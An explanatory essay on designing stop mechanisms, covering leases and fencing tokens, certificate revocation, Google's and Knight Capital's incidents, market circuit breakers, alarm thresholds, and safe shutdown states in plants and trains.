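Suppose an engineer orders all 40 copies of a refund program to stop, and 39 confirm. The last copy's server may have died, in which case the copy is harmless. The network may have lost the order, so the copy is still paying refunds, or it may have lost only the reply. The copy may also be overloaded and about to stop. The engineer can't tell which of these is true, even by waiting longer. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong" and describes an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

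Distributed systems can be slow to detect even the loss of a whole building. On 20 October 2026, a power failure shut down a Google data centre in Britain. Google Cloud reported that some databases began their automatic switch to standby copies elsewhere up to 95 minutes late, because the notifications that trigger the switch were slow to arrive. Data-processing jobs in the data centre did not respond to cancellation requests until it came back, and then the jobs recovered too. A machine that loses power may resume its work when the power returns unless something makes it check for a stop order first.

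### Sending an order or letting permission expire

To stop copies that don't respond, the operator can either keep sending the stop order to every copy or give each copy a lease to run that expires unless the control plane renews it.

| | Pushing an order | Letting permission expire |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in contact | Stops within seconds | Stops when it next asks for renewal |
| A copy out of contact | Keeps running until contact returns | Stops when its permission runs out |
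| What the operator must know | Where every copy is | Nothing about the individual copies |
| If the control plane fails | Work continues, but nobody can stop it | Work stops, needed or not |
| Cost on an ordinary day | Almost none | Constant renewals |

Pushing becomes less reliable as the number of copies grows. Suppose the shop has become a large retailer with 10,000 copies, which engineers call workers, and each receives a given message with probability 0.999. An order then misses ten workers on average, and the chance that it reaches all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. If the network loses messages at random, a second attempt reaches nearly all the workers that the first one missed. But it cannot reach a worker whose connection is down, and that worker may be the one with the fault.

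### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation might hold a ten-second lease on a file, during which the server cannot change the file without the workstation's approval. To install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one does not answer, the server waits for that lease to expire and then installs the new version, without needing to find out whether the workstation has crashed or only lost its connection.

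In an earlier design, the Andrew file system, the server pushed a notice to workstations when a file changed. If it could not reach a workstation, it made the change anyway, and that workstation could go on using the old file. Andrew's designers limited this by making workstations check in every ten minutes, but that still let a workstation use an old file for much longer than a ten-second lease would have.

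Gray and Cheriton also describe a version for large numbers of machines. For files that everyone reads and few people change, the server regularly broadcasts one message that extends all the leases. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for it to expire. The server does not have to contact thousands of machines individually or collect their replies. A retailer could likewise stop its refund program by leaving refunds out of the next renewal.

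### The longest possible stop time

Let *L* be the length of the lease, ρ the largest fraction by which a worker's clock may run slow, and *A* the longest time an action can take once it has begun. The limit on the stop time follows in four steps:

1. The engineer gives the order at time zero, and from then on the lease server refuses all renewals. Every lease still in force therefore dates from time zero or earlier.
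2. Each worker starts its countdown when it sends a renewal request, which is always before the server grants it. No countdown that matters began after time zero.
3. A slow clock stretches the countdown. *L* seconds on the worker's clock last at most *L*/(1 − ρ) real seconds, which is close to *L* + ρ*L* when ρ is small.
4. A worker may begin an action just before its lease runs out, and then needs up to *A* more seconds to finish.

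stop time ≤ *L*/(1 − ρ) + *A* ≈ *L* + ρ*L* + *A*

With a 60-second lease, 1% clock drift and a 5-second action, the limit is 60 + 0.6 + 5 = 65.6 seconds. Under that limit, the stray refund copy, which ran for eight minutes after the order and issued 48 wrong refunds, would have issued six or seven. A worker still in contact stops sooner. If it asks for renewal every 20 seconds, it is refused within about 20 seconds and finishes within 25. The operator can also push an order that stops such workers within seconds, and rely on the lease to stop the others.

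The second step is easy to get wrong. If workers start the countdown when the reply arrives, the reply's travel time adds to the limit. A 90-second delay like GitHub's would raise the limit to more than two and a half minutes. To prevent this, Gray and Cheriton subtract the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the time the holder may use.

They also point out that the dangerous clock errors are a slow clock on the worker and a fast clock on the server. A slow worker clock lets the worker carry on after its lease has ended, and a fast server clock would make the control plane report too early that everything had stopped. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The clocks need not show the same time, as long as their drift has a known limit, because the server can state the lease as a duration.

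A properly working computer clock drifts by only seconds a day, so 1% is a generous allowance. But a time-of-day clock can also jump when a person or program corrects it, so a worker should time its lease with a clock that counts only elapsed time. Kleppmann criticised Redis, a widely used data store, for using a time-of-day clock to decide when entries expire.

### What leases cost

If 10,000 workers each renew a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, the lease server handles 500 renewals a second. Every worker also depends on this server. If it fails, a worker that was about to renew has 40 seconds left on its lease, so a longer outage begins to stop healthy workers. After 60 seconds, all of them have stopped. A longer lease makes these false stops less likely but delays intended ones. The figures in the table are for workers that always renew after a third of the lease.

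| Lease | Longest stop time | Renewals for 10,000 workers | Server outage that starts to halt healthy workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 2,000 a second | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 66 seconds | 500 a second | 40 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 11 seconds | 50 a second | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 24 hours | 24 hours 15 minutes | One every 3 seconds | 16 hours |

Operators can run the lease service on several machines, so that it survives the loss of some. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that normally had five servers and needed at least three of them running. One group of five might serve 10,000 machines. The servers elected a master, which held its own lease of a few seconds so that two servers could never act as master at once. Two recent elections to replace a failed master had taken four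 and six seconds, but some took as long as 30. Healthy workers would keep running through a 30-second election if their own leases lasted 60 seconds, but not if they lasted 15.

The lease server can also be overloaded when it recovers from an outage. After a minute of downtime, all 10,000 workers request a new lease at once, sending as many requests as the server normally receives in 20 seconds. If this overloads the server, the workers retry together and overload it again. The usual remedy is for each worker to wait a random time before retrying, and to lengthen the wait after every failure.

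### Workers that outlive their lease

The limit of 65.6 seconds assumes that no action takes longer than five seconds. A worker can break that assumption even if the refund code has no bugs. Many programming languages occasionally freeze a program while they reclaim unused memory, and Kleppmann reports freezes of several minutes. Suppose a worker checks its lease, finds ten seconds left and then freezes for two minutes. When it resumes, it sends the refund even though the lease has expired. Adding another check just before the payment does not help, because the freeze can fall between the two. HBase, a large database program, once had a bug of this kind.

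The remedy is for the service that receives the request to check it too. Each time the lease server grants a lease to a new holder, it issues a fencing token, a number one higher than the last, which the holder attaches to every request. In Kleppmann's example, one worker gets number 33, then freezes, and its lease expires. Another worker takes over with number 34 and writes to the storage service. When the first worker resumes and sends its write, the storage service rejects it because 33 is lower than the highest number received so far.

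The receiver's check takes little code. Burrows writes that a file server needs one extra number in each write request and one "if" statement that rejects a number lower than the current one. etcd, an open-source data store that offers leases, includes two demonstration programs that reproduce the failure with a lease alone and show that the receiver's check prevents it.

Kleppmann's scheme needs a small change before it can serve as a stop mechanism. The storage service rejects a request numbered 33 only after it has received one numbered 34. When the retailer halts all refunds, no other worker takes over, so no request numbered 34 arrives, and a late refund numbered 33 would still go through. To stop refunds, the operator must therefore also tell the bank to refuse any request numbered below 34. Reaching one bank reliably is much easier than reaching 10,000 workers.

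The lease server could instead write the expiry time into each permission and sign it, and the bank could compare that time with its own clock. The bank would then reject a late request without receiving a stop order, whether the request came from a frozen worker or had spent 90 seconds in the network. This requires the clocks of the lease server and the bank to agree closely.

Groups of servers that share a disk often use a cruder method. Only one server may be active at a time, because two servers writing to the disk at once could ruin its contents. When the active server stops responding, the standby cuts that server's power by sending a command to its management computer or to a remotely controlled power strip. The standby takes over only after the device confirms the power is off. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". It sometimes shuts down a healthy server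 that had only lost contact. If the link between two servers breaks, each may also try to shut down the other, so larger groups give the order only from the side that still has a majority of the servers.

### Web certificates

Both pushing and expiry have been tried on the web, on a far larger scale. A web certificate is a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept the certificate until it expires. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority revokes the certificate, but the thief can keep impersonating the site to any browser that has not received notice of the revocation.

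Certificate authorities have long published lists of revoked certificates, but the lists are too big for browsers to download regularly. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the combined size of about 3,000 current lists at 300 megabytes. The alternative was an online check, in which the browser queried the authority about each certificate it encountered. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) explains why this failed. Browsers often cannot reach the authority, for example when a hotel's wireless network blocks everything except its own login page. If browsers required an answer, the login page would not load either, so they "failed open", meaning they connected anyway when a check got no answer. But an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the check as well, and the browser will then accept a revoked certificate.

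The checks were also slow, taking nearly a second on average, and revealed to the authority which sites each person visited. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were still serving. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many of these often skipped the revocation check, and the mobile browsers never checked.

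Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates, closed its online service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. At its peak that year, the service answered about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists, but in January 2026 it also began to offer every site certificates that expire after 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and notes that without these shorter certificates, a stolen key could remain useful for up to 90 days. Google's certificate authority also offers six-day certificates, according to Helme (2026), in *Blink and you'll miss them*.

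Few sites have made the change so far. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* stated in July 2026 that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. The default lifetime will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. From March 2029, industry rules will cap all publicly trusted certificates at 47 days.

Short certificate lifetimes face the same obstacle as short leases, because they leave little time to repair a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. On that schedule, the owner of a 90-day certificate has 30 days to repair a broken renewal system before visitors start to see errors. The owner of a six-day certificate has about 53 hours, so if renewal fails on a Friday evening, the certificate could expire before anyone returns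 to work.

Pushing revocations to browsers has become much better. Firefox's desktop version now downloads a compressed record of all four million or so revocations and updates it every 12 hours, using an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla reports that the list Google sends to Chrome takes about 600 kilobytes and covers only about 1% of revocations. A browser that already holds the list does not need to contact a server to check a suspicious certificate. An attacker can still block the updates, but ImperialViolet notes that the attacker has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation.

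For a Firefox user, this push is considerably faster than a six-day expiry. The push does not protect people whose browsers lack a full list, but expiry does. Shorter lifetimes also keep the list small, because an authority can drop a revoked certificate from the list once the certificate expires. A retailer can likewise use pushed orders for speed and leases to stop the workers that the orders miss.

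### Google's red button

A pushed order can be slow even when the network is working. On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud's control plane disrupted services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google had added a new kind of quota check, along with a "red button" to switch it off. Engineers installed the code one region at a time, but the faulty part didn't run during the rollout because it needed a new type of policy to trigger it. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and the program crashed whenever it read them.

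| Time since the policy change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reached every region, and Service Control began to crash repeatedly |
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | It had reached every region, and the smaller ones began to recover |
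| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The largest affected regions, such as us-central1 in Iowa, had recovered |

The engineers knew what to switch off within about 10 minutes, but they needed about 15 more to prepare the kill switch and another 15 to distribute it. The harmful policy had reached the same systems in seconds. When engineers must first build a kill switch and then send it through the ordinary process for software changes, they can stop the program only as fast as that process allows.

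The largest regions recovered late because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random, increasing intervals, which prevents this kind of overload, so engineers had to limit how fast the copies started. The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, and the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

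In *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, Congdon (2025) considers the lack of a gradual rollout the most embarrassing admission in Google's report. Google promised to keep new features off by default and to send global data out in stages, with time to catch mistakes. Staging is sensible for most changes, but it would also slow down a stop order sent by the same route. A company therefore needs a separate, fast route that carries only "off" commands. It must also test each command, because one that reaches every machine in seconds can break them just as quickly, as happened at Cloudflare in December 2025.

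### What the order has to cover

Stopping every known copy of a program may not stop everything the program has started. The retailer's refunds could continue in at least five ways.

| What keeps acting | Why it survives | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes, the programs that the refund program has started | On most operating systems, ending a program does not end the programs it started | End the whole group, or shut down the virtual machine that contains it |
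| Replacement copies | The control plane starts a new copy when one disappears | Set the required number of copies to zero first |
| Queued jobs | The queue stores refunds separately, and another program may process them | Block the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | A timer starts the nightly refund run whether or not the daytime program is working | Disable the timer |
| Credentials already issued | Whoever holds one can use it until it expires | Revoke them at the service that accepts them |

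The order of these steps matters because the control plane will replace the running copies if an engineer ends them first. It is better to start by preventing new work through the control plane, the timers and the queue. The engineer then has the bank refuse the program's credentials, ends the remaining processes and their children, and checks the bank's records for any refunds that still go through. If the fault is doing serious damage every second, blocking the credentials should come first.

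A credential that outlasts a lease can undo the limit the lease sets. Suppose each worker holds a 60-second lease but also a login token that the bank accepts for an hour. A worker that checks its lease stops within 65.6 seconds, but a child process that copied the token and doesn't check the lease can keep paying refunds for the rest of the hour. The longest-lasting permission sets the real stop time, so each token should expire no later than the lease under which the worker obtained it. Any permission that a worker passes to another program should also expire by then.

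Stopping every copy requires an inventory of everything that can act. A list maintained by hand soon goes out of date, because programs start other programs without the maintainers' knowledge. It is more reliable to issue permission only through a service that records who received it, what it allows, when it expires and which program requested it. Anything missing from the record then has no valid permission. The record can be small. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a client with a hundred leases takes about one kilobyte, so 10,000 such clients would take roughly ten megabytes.

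The record can still miss a password that an engineer typed into a script, or a key that two programs share. To find these, the retailer can compare the record with the bank's log of who requested each refund. A refund requested with a credential that is not in the record, or from a server that should not have that credential, points to something the stop order would not have reached.

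## When should a machine order the stop instead of a person?

Even when the operators know which credentials to revoke, someone still has to decide to revoke them. In the refund example, the engineer on duty spent three minutes checking payments before ordering the stop, and the shop made 720 wrong payments in that time. A program could have ordered the stop as soon as the alarm sounded, but it would also have halted refunds after every busy holiday that set off the alarm by mistake.

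### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened that morning.

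The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When trading began, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had traded. It made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

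Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing enforced the limit. The monitoring tool did not display it or raise an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old function as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

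After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. On average, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds. Knight already had the technology, which it used to shut down some strategies of one trading group automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

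### Limits that act before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. These controls act before an order reaches the exchange, so they don't depend on a person noticing the problem first.

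A limit works well only if its threshold is well chosen. In its guidance on the *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists firms that set thresholds unreasonable for their business or exempted certain types of order.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a kill switch as well as limits. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel the faulty ones and leave the rest. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw the orders, though the firm does not need a single button for all its systems.

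Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a kill switch alone would have left Knight with everything it had already bought. The EU regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires the system to switch itself off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. For problems that need judgement, the firm's monitoring must alert staff within five seconds.

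### Halting a whole market

Stock exchanges can automatically stop trading for everyone at once. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges, FINRA and industry advisers, describes rules dating from 2012. The rules base a stop on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
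|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The exchanges had trouble choosing these numbers. In 1988 they set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. They later raised it to 350 points, but share prices rose faster, and by October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% was enough to halt trading. A second threshold closed the market for the day after a fall of about 7%. The SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low, so the exchanges changed to percentages, starting at 10%. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds again. The shop would repeat the 1988 mistake if it capped refunds at a fixed number a day,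 because its growth would eventually trigger the stop.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% threshold halted US trading on four days. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened. The Working Group found that all of the more than 9,000 share listings halted in good time. But halting trading in futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, depended on people. Staff at the futures exchange CME waited for an announcement on a conference call and then halted trading by hand, about a minute after each threshold was crossed. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

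Critics argue that automatic trading halts can cause the falls they are supposed to interrupt. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell as the index nears the threshold that triggers one, pushing the index below it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The Working Group found no sign that selling sped up as the market neared the 7% or 13% threshold, and drew no conclusion about 20%, which the market has never reached under these rules. Its main argument was that the index fell further after every halt but always turned back up before it was down 13%. That is fairly weak evidence about the approach to 7%, and the group's members run the exchanges or trade on them. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' industry association, examined trades and quotes from the same days and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers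 Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more right after trading resumed, but that buyers returned, especially for the shares that had fallen most.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* about how a market behaves as it nears a halt. In their mathematical model, volatility rises drastically near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model.

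In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% at 1:12 p.m. and reached 7% within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January, the market closed for the day at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after that day's first halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the mechanism was "not the main reason" for the slump but had done more harm than good.

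Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not change. They found no such pattern in an earlier period without the rule, although the index had moved far enough then to have triggered a halt. Near the threshold, more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of offers stayed the same. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

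The evidence for a magnet effect is therefore stronger in China than in the United States. One likely reason is that China's threshold for a short halt was only two percentage points from its threshold for ending the trading day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The American thresholds of 1997 were also close together, and the Working Group reports a consensus that this may have added to the selling. A designer who sets several thresholds should leave enough room between them for the first stop to take effect.

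### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers also use the name "circuit breaker" for a control that sits between a program and a service it calls. It normally counts failed or slow replies and cuts off requests so that an overloaded service can recover. The shop could adapt it to count second refunds for the same order. It would run the breaker outside the refund program so that a faulty update could not disable both.

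| State | What happens to refunds | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go to the bank | Opens if more than 20 of the last 100 were repeats |
| Open | None go to the bank | Becomes half-open after 30 seconds |
| Half-open | Ten go through as a trial | Closes if at most two are repeats; otherwise opens again |

The terms "open" and "closed" come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the switch is closed. A closed breaker therefore lets activity continue, whereas a "fail-closed" control blocks activity when it fails.

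Suppose the shop normally pays 240 refunds a minute and 2% of them are repeats, because some customers send back the items in an order separately. If the breaker opened at more than five repeats in 100, ordinary repeats would open it by chance about every nine minutes. If it opened at more than 20 in 100, that would almost never happen. During the fault, about half of all payments are repeats, so the breaker would open in roughly five seconds, after about 20 wrong refunds, compared with the 1,680 the shop made before the engineer gave the order.

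However, a product recall could push repeats above 20%, and the automatic stop would then halt thousands of legitimate refunds. The shop can estimate chance variation from its records, but it has to think of recalls in advance.

The half-open state's automatic retry makes sense for an overloaded service, which often recovers by itself. A bug, however, would still be there after 30 seconds. Each trial of ten refunds would let through about five wrong ones, so the shop would keep making about ten wrong payments a minute. For a fault like this, the breaker should stay open until a person resets it, as the EU requires for a trading strategy that has run too many times.

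### A thousand false alarms a day

Repeat refunds are easy to count, but many other dangers are harder to recognise and much rarer, so even a good detector for them will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose a large retailer's program handles a million customer sessions a day, and in ten of them somebody is using it to steal. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

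9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If every alarm halted the whole program, the retailer would have a stop about every 86 seconds, nearly all of them unnecessary. Sending every alarm to a person wouldn't work either. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 84 hours a day, and a reviewer who sees one real case in every 112 alarms soon learns to expect a false one.

The retailer can still respond automatically if the first response does little harm. With about 111 false alarms for each true one, an automatic action is worthwhile if the damage it prevents in one real case exceeds the harm it does in 111 false ones. Holding a session's payments for ten minutes could easily meet that condition, but closing the customer's account probably would not.

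A second check can then justify a stronger response. Suppose a different detector examines only the flagged sessions, again catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it leaves about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones.

| Evidence | Alarms a day | False alarms for each true one | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
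| One detector | About 1,009 | 111 | Hold that session's payments for ten minutes |
| Both detectors | About 18 | 1.2 | End the session and revoke its credentials |
| A person confirms a wider fault, or alarms surge | Few | Depends on the cause | Halt the feature for everyone |

Adding the second check raises the number of missed dangerous sessions from one a day to about two. The temporary hold limits what a thief can do in a session that the second detector wrongly clears, but only for ten minutes. A designer who cannot accept the extra miss could use three detectors and 2-out-of-3 voting.

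The number of alarms is useful evidence. If false alarms arrive evenly, the first detector raises about 42 an hour and would almost never raise 100 by chance. A jump to 100 suggests a problem with the whole program or with the detector, and the retailer can reasonably pause the feature while someone finds out which.

An automatic stop should usually begin with the smallest part of the system that contains the danger, and widen as further evidence confirms it. But when damage grows quickly and a pause does little harm, the machine should stop everything within its reach first and let people narrow the stop afterwards. At Knight Capital, the narrow stop would have disconnected one server, but nobody knew which server was at fault. Disconnecting the whole order-sending program would have delayed some customers' orders and prevented most of the $460 million loss.

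### Why people do not press the button

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites press reports that surveillance video showed riders passing him for more than 20 minutes. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on, but none pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator. A transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

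The danger was visible, and nobody needed permission or special knowledge to press the button. Perez cites research that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so indifference cannot be the usual explanation. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey were willing to help but did not press the button, which would have worked. They may not have noticed it, or may have thought it was for staff.

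Workplaces have tried to remove some of these doubts by giving every worker the authority to stop dangerous work, as the US offshore rules do. But the escalator riders already had that authority, and it was not enough. A worker may still be unsure whether the danger is serious, or assume that a more senior colleague has noticed it and chosen to continue. The worker may also hesitate because stopping causes immediate, obvious disruption to prevent harm that might never come.

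Knight's staff faced the same choice with no agreed threshold for acting. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A written threshold helps because the person who stops the system is following a rule and does not have to defend a personal judgement. Once a company has written down a measurable threshold, though, a program can usually enforce it faster than a person can.

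Besides being reluctant to order a stop, people may lack the means or authority to do so. Perez had two language models independently classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and they found no stop in about 80%. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly technical means in incidents involving AI agents, and mostly legal or institutional authority in incidents of economic or informational harm.

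### Stopping unless somebody objects

A designer can make the system stop after an alarm unless an engineer tells it to continue. If the engineer does nothing, the system goes to its safe state, as with a dead-man control. The engineer can still prevent a false stop, and a necessary stop no longer depends on the engineer having the courage to order it.

In the refund example, the alarm sounded after four minutes. If refunds had stopped automatically one minute later, the shop would have made 1,200 wrong payments instead of 1,680. If the alarm had been false, customers would have waited two minutes while the engineer finished checking. An automatic stop helps far more when the engineer is asleep and nobody answers the alarm.

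A stop that people can override works only if they do not override it out of habit. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system raised 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others, known as soft blocks, and the system did not require anyone to read them first.

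After a Citigroup trader made a mistake entering a basket of shares to sell, orders worth $196 billion reached the program that executes trades, and it sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. A team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 real-time alerts. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it, and Citigroup's New York desk already had such a block.

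The soft blocks failed partly because the person who had made the mistake could also dismiss the warning. EU rules make an override harder. A trading firm may release an order that its automatic controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, and only if its risk managers verify the release and a designated person authorises it. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review the reasons.

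The shop could adopt the same approach. After an alarm, the engineer would see one line with the number and value of the suspicious refunds, and could let refunds continue for ten minutes by entering a reason. A second extension would need a colleague's approval. Once losses passed a fixed limit, refunds would stop regardless of anyone's response.

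## What state should a stop leave the system in, and how does it restart?

An automatic stop can interrupt the refund program at any moment, even halfway through a payment. The designer has to choose in advance what state to leave the program in, and turning it off is often the wrong choice.

### Shutting down a refinery in order

A chemical plant can be at its most dangerous while it is stopping. Perez explains that the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that an abrupt halt may release them. For example, if a reactor mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react, cutting all the power stops the cooling pump while the liquids already inside keep reacting and get hotter. It is safer to shut off the feed first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, release the pressure, and only then switch off the pumps.

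A plant can also wait in a standby state, which needs its own safety limits. ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a standby mode called Safe Park for the unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline. One part of this unit contains flammable hydrocarbons and another contains air. In February 2015, the unit was in Safe Park while staff prepared for maintenance. The flow of steam holding back the hydrocarbons had dropped too low, so they flowed backwards through the unit and reached a pollution filter that was still switched on. Sparks from the filter ignited them, and the explosion threw debris close to tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic.

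ExxonMobil had set no safe operating limits for its standby mode, Safe Park, and had not decided what conditions would require a full shutdown, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017). The Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* explains that one valve, a critical safeguard in normal operation, could not keep air and hydrocarbons apart in standby.

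A similar unit in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded in April 2018 during a planned shutdown. *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (Yersiz, 2023) reports that the accident injured 36 people and caused $550 million in property damage. Yersiz, the board's lead investigator, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the unit could not shut down safely because safeguards were missing.

Designers therefore need to check every protection in both the stopped and running states, and decide which parts must stay on. The shop, for instance, should keep recording payments when it stops refunds, or nobody will know afterwards who has been paid.

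A safe state must also last until somebody deals with the problem. The oil train at Lac-Mégantic stayed still only while air pressure helped hold its brakes. Perez reports that after the disaster, Canada's transport department banned railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### A train halted at the edge of a platform

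The best place to handle an emergency on the London Underground is usually a station. Pulling a passenger alarm on the Central Line therefore applies the brakes only if at least part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise, the train continues to the next station.

On 25 August 2013, a train started to leave Holland Park station with smoke coming from a faulty motor. A passenger pulled the alarm almost at once, and the train stopped after about five metres, with part of its first car in the tunnel and the rest of the train beside the platform. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes the next four minutes.

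The doors stayed locked. The rules would have required the driver to open them before investigating if the whole train had been at the platform. But part of it was in the tunnel, where passengers could touch a live rail, so the driver had to investigate first. Passengers shouted "there's a fire" over the intercom, but the driver heard "there's a fight" and walked back to look without taking a radio. Controllers saw on camera that people were climbing out but could not reach the driver. Passengers in most of the train heard no announcement. About 13 people, including children, escaped between the cars.

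Nobody reported an injury. The smoke appeared to end once the train stopped, and a fire was highly unlikely to spread. The passengers did not know this, and climbing out put them at risk of falling onto the track. A safe state for a system with people inside has to include telling them what is happening and giving them a way out.

The controllers had missed a better time to stop the train. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and for 73 seconds a controller could have radioed the driver to wait at Holland Park. Stopping it later also stranded another train in the tunnel behind it.

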